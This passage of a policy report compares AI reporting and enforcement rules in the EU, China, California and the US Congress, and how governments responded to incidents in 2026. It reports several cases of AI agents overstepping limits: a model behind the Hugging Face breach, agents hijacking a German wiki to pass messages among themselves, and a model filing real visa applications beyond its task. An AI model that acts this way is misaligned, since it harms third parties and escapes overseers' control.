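Developers of the most advanced models have further duties under the Act, which presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, they must notify the Commission when they know they are developing such a model, and must assess and reduce its risks. Article 55 also requires them to evaluate the model, secure it, and report serious incidents without undue delay.

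The Act leaves most of the detail to a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. A company can show that it complies with the Act by following the Code or by other adequate means. The Commission says most of the relevant companies have signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Meta refused to sign when the Code came out.

A company that signs the safety chapter sends the AI Office a model report before it puts a new model on the European market. The report describes the model and its safeguards, explains why the company considers the remaining risks acceptable, and gives the evaluation results. It must also include at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. Officials can see from these samples what the tasks looked like and whether the model seemed to be trying. SB 53 requires large developers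 to provide only a summary of their results.

The Code also covers a company's own use of its models. It requires a report to describe how the model has been used, "including its use in the development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models", as quoted by Charnock and colleagues. Like SB 53, the Code doesn't specify what companies should disclose about such use. The European report is due only when a model goes on the market, so unlike California's periodic summaries, it need not cover a model the company never releases.

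The Code's deadlines for reporting incidents vary with the type of harm. Once a company learns that its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of a model's weights, it has five days to report the breach, even if nobody was injured.

### The AI Office's first enforcement

For the first year, the EU's AI Office could only ask developers to cooperate. As Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains, since 2 August 2026 it has been able to compel them. It can start by demanding documents and answers, and can fine a company that gives incomplete or misleading ones. If the answers are not enough to judge whether the company complies, or if officials want to investigate a systemic risk, the Office can demand access to the model and evaluate it, with outside experts if necessary. It can also require safety measures or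 order a model off the market. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, so a company with a turnover of $40 billion could owe $1.2 billion.

The Commission said it would still try technical discussions with developers first, but it sent formal demands within weeks. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers in the EU, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the first requests went out on 24 August under the title "Simple request for information". He adds that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55.

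More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received information requests from the EU, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (The Star, 2026) describes the requests as a preliminary step that may lead to formal investigations.

The AI Office also asked OpenAI and Anthropic about their models' break-ins. JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies* (2026) reports that the companies had already told EU officials about these cases. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarizes Euronews reporting, says the AI Office found the documents they had volunteered insufficient. The office's questions covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

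The AI Office could therefore treat the companies' voluntary disclosures as a starting point, which Cal OES had no express power to do.

The answers remain confidential, so outsiders can't yet judge how much information the questions added. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open as early as December.

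The companies may argue that the Act doesn't apply. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) raises doubts about whether it covers models that escape from a test, and *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and OpenAI never meant to release the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach.

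However, the Commission's guidelines treat a model's life cycle as beginning with its main training run, and developers have to manage systemic risks throughout it. The argument for the exclusion is also weaker for any model that was already on sale when its developer tested it. If the companies' reading prevails, the EU will have the same gap as SB 53, whose definition of a frontier model may leave out models still in training.

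OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on an earlier case in which its agents took over a dormant German wiki and used it to exchange messages. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed the filing but would not say when it arrived. The incident happened in the spring, so the date would help show whether OpenAI reported it without undue delay, as required. Regnier added that such reports are "not just a tick-box" and must be precise about the measures a company plans to take.

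There is no sign that anyone was injured in the German case, so SB 53 probably did not require a report on it.

The AI Office appears not to have used its power to evaluate a model yet, although the possibility that it could may already affect negotiations. Before August, Anthropic faced pressure to give EU institutions access to Claude Mythos. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quoted Regnier as saying that once the powers took effect, the Commission would "ensure to receive, if needed," that access.

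Testing will take skilled staff. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the AI Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 60 independent experts sit on its Scientific Panel, and Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, advises it on testing and evaluation.

### Filing before launch in China

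China makes companies report before they offer a service to the public. Its rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, created a registry run by the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. The Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, extended this approach to chatbots and similar services. Both sets of rules apply to services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes most public chatbots.

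China's algorithm registry collects much more information than it publishes. *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, a 2022 Carnegie Endowment paper by Matt Sheehan and Sharon Du, examines the filing instructions and the first public entries. Officials asked companies which datasets they had used to train an algorithm, where the data came from and whether it included biometric or other personal information. Companies also had to submit a security self-assessment. The public saw only a short description of what each algorithm did and how it worked.

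In China, a company files a security assessment for generative AI, along with its rules for labelling data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions. A technical document issued by a state standards committee in early 2024 set the pass marks. A company had to write at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, put at least 1,000 of them to its model, and find at least 90 percent of the answers acceptable. The model also had to refuse at least 95 percent of a sample of questions that it should not answer, and no more than 5 percent of a sample of harmless ones.

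China can set pass marks because an official can read a single answer and decide whether it is forbidden. The 31 risks it tests for include inciting subversion, discrimination, and violations of privacy or business secrets. They do not include helping someone make a virus or escaping the developer's control, and no single answer shows how much a model would do the first or whether it would do the second.

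Companies have a lot of influence over the result even with official pass marks. They write the questions and, at first, judge the answers, so they can make the test easier by choosing questions their models handle well. A model can also pass with up to 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000.

Chinese officials run their own tests. The Financial Times reported in *China deploys censors to create socialist AI* (2024) that they were putting batches of questions to models from companies including ByteDance, Alibaba and Moonshot. An employee of one AI company said that officials worked from its conference room and that the company failed at first for reasons that were not very clear. Under the Interim Measures, officials can also require a company to explain its training data and algorithms.

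The regulator publishes the name and provider of each generative AI service that completes the process, and announced that 302 had done so by the end of 2024. It doesn't publish the companies' assessments or its own test results, so outsiders can't see how well a service did. The Interim Measures apply only to models offered to the public in mainland China, so a company doesn't need to file under them for a model it uses only internally.

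### Effects so far

| | California (SB 53) | New York | Illinois | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 | Duties August 2025; enforcement August 2026 | Algorithms 2022; generative AI 2023 |
| Who receives reports | Cal OES | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency agency; attorney general also receives incident reports | AI Office | Cyberspace Administration |
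| Main triggers | Model release; incident with SB 53's harm or risk conditions | Same | Same | Model's market launch; serious incident | Launch of a public service |
| Incident deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | Without undue delay; five days for serious cyber breaches under the Code | Not part of the filing |
| Compulsory follow-up questions | No express power | Possible through new rules | No express power | Yes | Yes |
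| Official tests of the model | No | No | No, but annual compliance audits | Yes, apparently unused | Yes, in use |

China's rules have had the clearest effect on companies, which have had to change their models' answers to get the models approved. China's example shows that a government can combine self-assessment with its own tests, but it is little evidence of whether the same method would work for catastrophic risks.

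The European Commission has used its power to ask questions and received replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. It has also received at least one incident report on a break-in. Nobody outside the Commission can say yet whether it learned anything important. Its powers to evaluate models, fine developers and withdraw models remain untested.

The New York and Illinois provisions do not take effect until January. The 72-hour deadline will probably make little difference while so few events count as incidents. The New York office could change that through rulemaking, without another vote in the legislature, if the courts allow it. The Illinois audits will take longer to have an effect, but the published reports should also help other states. The same few companies must follow nearly identical rules in California, so Cal OES, which has no power to audit a company's framework, will be able to read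 an Illinois auditor's findings about it.

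## What governments did with the information

Within 11 months of SB 53 taking effect, a California state agency had recommended much stricter rules, and by early December 2026 members of Congress had drafted three bills that would let the federal government block dangerous models. The officials behind these proposals mostly justified them by pointing to break-ins that SB 53 had not required anyone to report. Supporters of reporting laws had expected officials to learn from the reports and then write better rules, which only the timing of the proposals seems to support.

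### Rules written before the reports arrived

The BIS survey of January 2024 had one visible result, the proposal for quarterly reports, which never took effect. Since the answers are confidential, outsiders can't tell whether they influenced other decisions, such as export controls or military purchases.

The laws in New York and Illinois draw more on SB 53's wording than on anything companies reported under it. New York finished amending its act in March 2026, when SB 53 had been in effect for less than three months. Illinois's governor signed that state's law on 6 July, 15 days before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach. CSIS explains the pattern politically. It says the most ambitious state bills failed, while modest ones that matched what companies already did became law and could serve as a model for Congress.

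Congress had also begun work on legislation before the summer's news. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) describes a 25 June bill on reporting models' dangerous capabilities. The first version of the FRONTIER Act followed on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, so its sponsors had almost certainly drafted most of it before then. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), this version would have required model cards, risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with duties depending on a developer's size. Its sponsors wanted national standards in place of differing state rules.

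### The September order in California

On 18 September, Governor Newsom gave state agencies until 16 November to recommend changes to California's AI safety laws. In his order, he justified this by citing "revelations" about hacking by AI agents and apparent attempts to make biological weapons. He didn't cite any report filed under SB 53. The public knew about the hacking mainly from the companies' own announcements, and from victims and reporters. Newsom didn't say how the biological weapons cases had come to light.

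Other events added to the pressure. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) reports that an Anthropic researcher had resigned earlier that month, warning that AI could "kill all humans", and that former colleagues quickly agreed. Several industry leaders had also just endorsed a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow development.

SB 53 did influence what Newsom asked for. In August, Cal OES had told legislators that the Hugging Face breach fell outside the law's definition of a critical safety incident. Newsom now asked for a definition that would include "a range of loss-of-control incidents" and cover the recent cases. The state had learned from an incident outside its reporting rule that the rule was too narrow.

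Newsom also asked about requiring a "kill switch", a way to shut a model down in an emergency, an idea from SB 1047, the bill he had vetoed two years earlier. The order's only immediate effect was to bring forward deadlines in two laws he had just signed. SB 813's rules on independent verifiers are now due eight months earlier, in May 2027, and AB 1405's register of auditors is due 13 months earlier, in December 2027.

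### The November recommendations

California's Government Operations Agency published its response, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on 18 November. It had consulted the state's Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts, including Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office. According to the Governor's summary, the report recommends that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment. This would replace SB 53's central approach of letting each large developer write its own standard.

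Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) lists further recommendations. Developers would have 48 hours instead of 15 days to report a critical safety incident. The state would license auditors and could revoke their licences. Whistleblower protection would extend to contractors and former employees.

California could carry out part of each main recommendation with existing methods.

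| Recommendation | What the state could require now | What needs better measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline standards | Rules on isolating tests, keeping logs and controlling access to weights | A limit on how dangerous a model may be |
| Independent testing | Tests by outsiders, with published methods and results | A pass mark that reliably separates safe models from unsafe ones |
| Wider incident reporting | Notice whenever a model enters an outside system without permission | Very little, unless the definition again refers to catastrophic risk |
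| Emergency shutdown | Drills that show the company can stop every running copy | A way to tell that a model is about to cause serious harm |
| Caps on self-improving AI | Disclosure of the computing used to automate AI research | The level of automation at which the danger becomes unacceptable |

A shutdown drill is easy to judge, because an inspector can time how long the company takes. Deciding when to order a real shutdown is harder, but the recommendation makes it easier by reserving the state's power for cases where a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong, so officials would usually be reacting to something the model had already done. A company's switch would not stop a copy running on someone else's computers, for instance after the weights were stolen.

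Independent testing raises questions about evaluators' incentives as well as the science. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that evaluators are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies that hire them. The agency therefore suggested that state officials might assign evaluators to companies. That would make the results more independent, but the evaluators would still be using today's tests.

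Caps on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input, depend most on measurements that do not yet exist. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips and reports that AI agents are running research on 30,000 of them. The state would first have to define what counts as research run by AI agents, since an engineer may choose the question while an agent designs and runs the experiment. A careful definition could settle that, but nobody knows whether 30 percent is safe, or whether the limit should be 10 or 60 percent. METR was uncertain how to interpret even Anthropic's unpublished data on this. Any cap would be a precaution based on judgment, much like the compute threshold.

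Several of these ideas, including audits and kill switches, predate the incidents and the year of reports. A 2025 version of SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement to address opponents' concerns, according to the California State Assembly's analysis. The summer's break-ins made audits and kill switches easier to defend politically.

The recommendations are not yet binding. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after he takes office in January. His stated priorities are "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority". Incident reporting could start soon after a bill passed, without waiting for advances in evaluation science.

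### The White House pledge

President Trump opposed new legislation and chose a voluntary agreement. On 29 September he signed an accord with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI, and with Elon Musk, whose company xAI is now part of SpaceX. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies promised "robust internal controls", an independent external auditor to assess them, and a board committee to review the auditor's reports.

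Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the White House announced no way to enforce it. He told reporters that the companies were "going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). The accord left room for later regulation, stating that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps".

The commitments again came amid the break-ins and the industry's own calls to slow down. Duball writes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that on the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about cybersecurity months before the Hugging Face breach. The newspaper based its story on company emails. Investigators seek such documents with subpoenas, but here the public learned of them from journalists.

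In October a voluntary disclosure led more directly to a government demand. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes how Anthropic had asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website. It submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government.

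Trump's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, responded that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force's leaders warned that "delayed notification" would "not be tolerated". They put Emil Michael, a senior defense official, in charge of building a system for companies to warn the government of breaches, hacks and other problems. SB 53 would not have required a report on the visa forms, because nobody was hurt and the episode posed no obvious risk of catastrophe.

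The task force's demand has no statutory authority, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026). Companies still have reasons to comply, since the Pentagon's Emil Michael has threatened to use export controls and other executive powers against those that don't cooperate (The Information, *Pentagon's Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don't Cooperate*). Section 705 of the Defense Production Act, unless it lapses on 11 December, offers a more orderly way to demand the same facts, because a company threatened with export controls can't easily tell what it must report or what would happen if it didn't.

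The task force adopted a charter on 15 October that gave it 120 days, until about 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. It also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026).

In early December the White House added deadlines to the September accord. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that by 31 December each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January. The audits have no deadline, so a company could meet the December commitment to hire an auditor just by signing a contract.

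### Three bills in Congress

In mid-September Congress was still far from agreement, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). But the mood had changed. Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026) reports that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their AI bill. Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating a separate safety bill. LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* cites people familiar with those talks who said the main motive was the Anthropic researcher's resignation. If they are right, the researcher's public warning influenced that bill more than any document a company had filed.

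*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main proposals made by 4 December, none of which has become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| Proposal | How the regulator would learn about a model | Main powers |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised (Rep. Lori Trahan) | Independent verification organisations | Could block dangerous models, but would set no binding federal safety standards |
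| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | Independent verification organisations, before release | Would have to approve each advanced model before its release |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft (Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Would set safety standards, and could block releases and limit the pace of development |

The July version of FRONTIER relied heavily on documents that developers would write about themselves, as SB 53 does. Under MONITOR, a company that withheld evidence would risk losing permission to release its model, a far stronger incentive than a $1 million fine. SAFE AI would depend least on what developers choose to disclose, because government staff would test models before a company used them internally as well as before release. Those tests would cover the models for which SB 53 requires only confidential summaries.

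Unlike SB 53, all three would also require someone to decide when a model is too dangerous. MONITOR would require that decision for every advanced model, so weak tests could lead to a dangerous model being approved or a harmless one being delayed. SAFE AI would let the government limit the growth of capabilities or the "inputs" to development. A limit on inputs such as computing power could work with today's methods, but a limit on capabilities would need a reliable way to measure them.

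Most of SAFE AI's provisions would take effect 18 months after the bill passed, though the power to order an emergency halt would begin almost immediately. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, most provisions would start around July 2028. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the bill's biggest problem. It would give officials time to develop standards, but evaluation science may still not be ready by then.

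None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, a change from the July plan for uniform national standards. California could therefore enact its November recommendations even if Congress acted first. Newsom has asked Congress to adopt California's framework or treat it as a minimum. A federal law might add to developers' state duties instead of replacing them.

### Whether the reports led to the proposals

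A supporter of SB 53 could argue that the law worked much as intended. It gave legislators a specific definition to question Cal OES about in August, and less than six weeks later the governor asked for a better one. OpenAI framed its request for stricter rules as an extension of SB 53. Without the law, California would first have had to decide what an incident was and which agency should hear about it. Critics, and later the attorney general, could also hold companies to the promises in their published safety policies.

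The confidential summaries on internal use may also have prompted the proposals on self-improvement. Cal OES helped prepare the November recommendations and should have received several rounds of these summaries by then. However, one recommendation is that developers disclose how much computing they use to automate AI development, which suggests that the summaries don't reliably include this figure.

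The case against is that the reporting channels missed the events that changed lawmakers' minds. Hugging Face announced the intrusion, OpenAI and Anthropic published their own accounts, and journalists and a departing employee supplied much of the rest. Congress had no mandatory reports from frontier developers, yet its members moved in the same direction as California during the same months, in response to much of the same news. The comparison is rough, because members of Congress could also see what California was doing, but it suggests that the announcements alone would have been enough to produce stricter proposals.

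The public evidence supports both the critics' account of what caused the proposals and the SB 53 supporters' claim that an existing law made California's response faster and more specific. Neither side can yet point to a stricter rule that has taken effect because of the incidents. Even SB 813 and AB 1405, which Newsom signed in September, were introduced before the break-ins.

Voluntary announcements are also a poor substitute for a reporting duty, though they had more influence in 2026. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only about a third of the losses of control that, according to California's lawsuit, it admitted to the state. Lawmakers were reacting to cases that companies had chosen to describe or that others had discovered.
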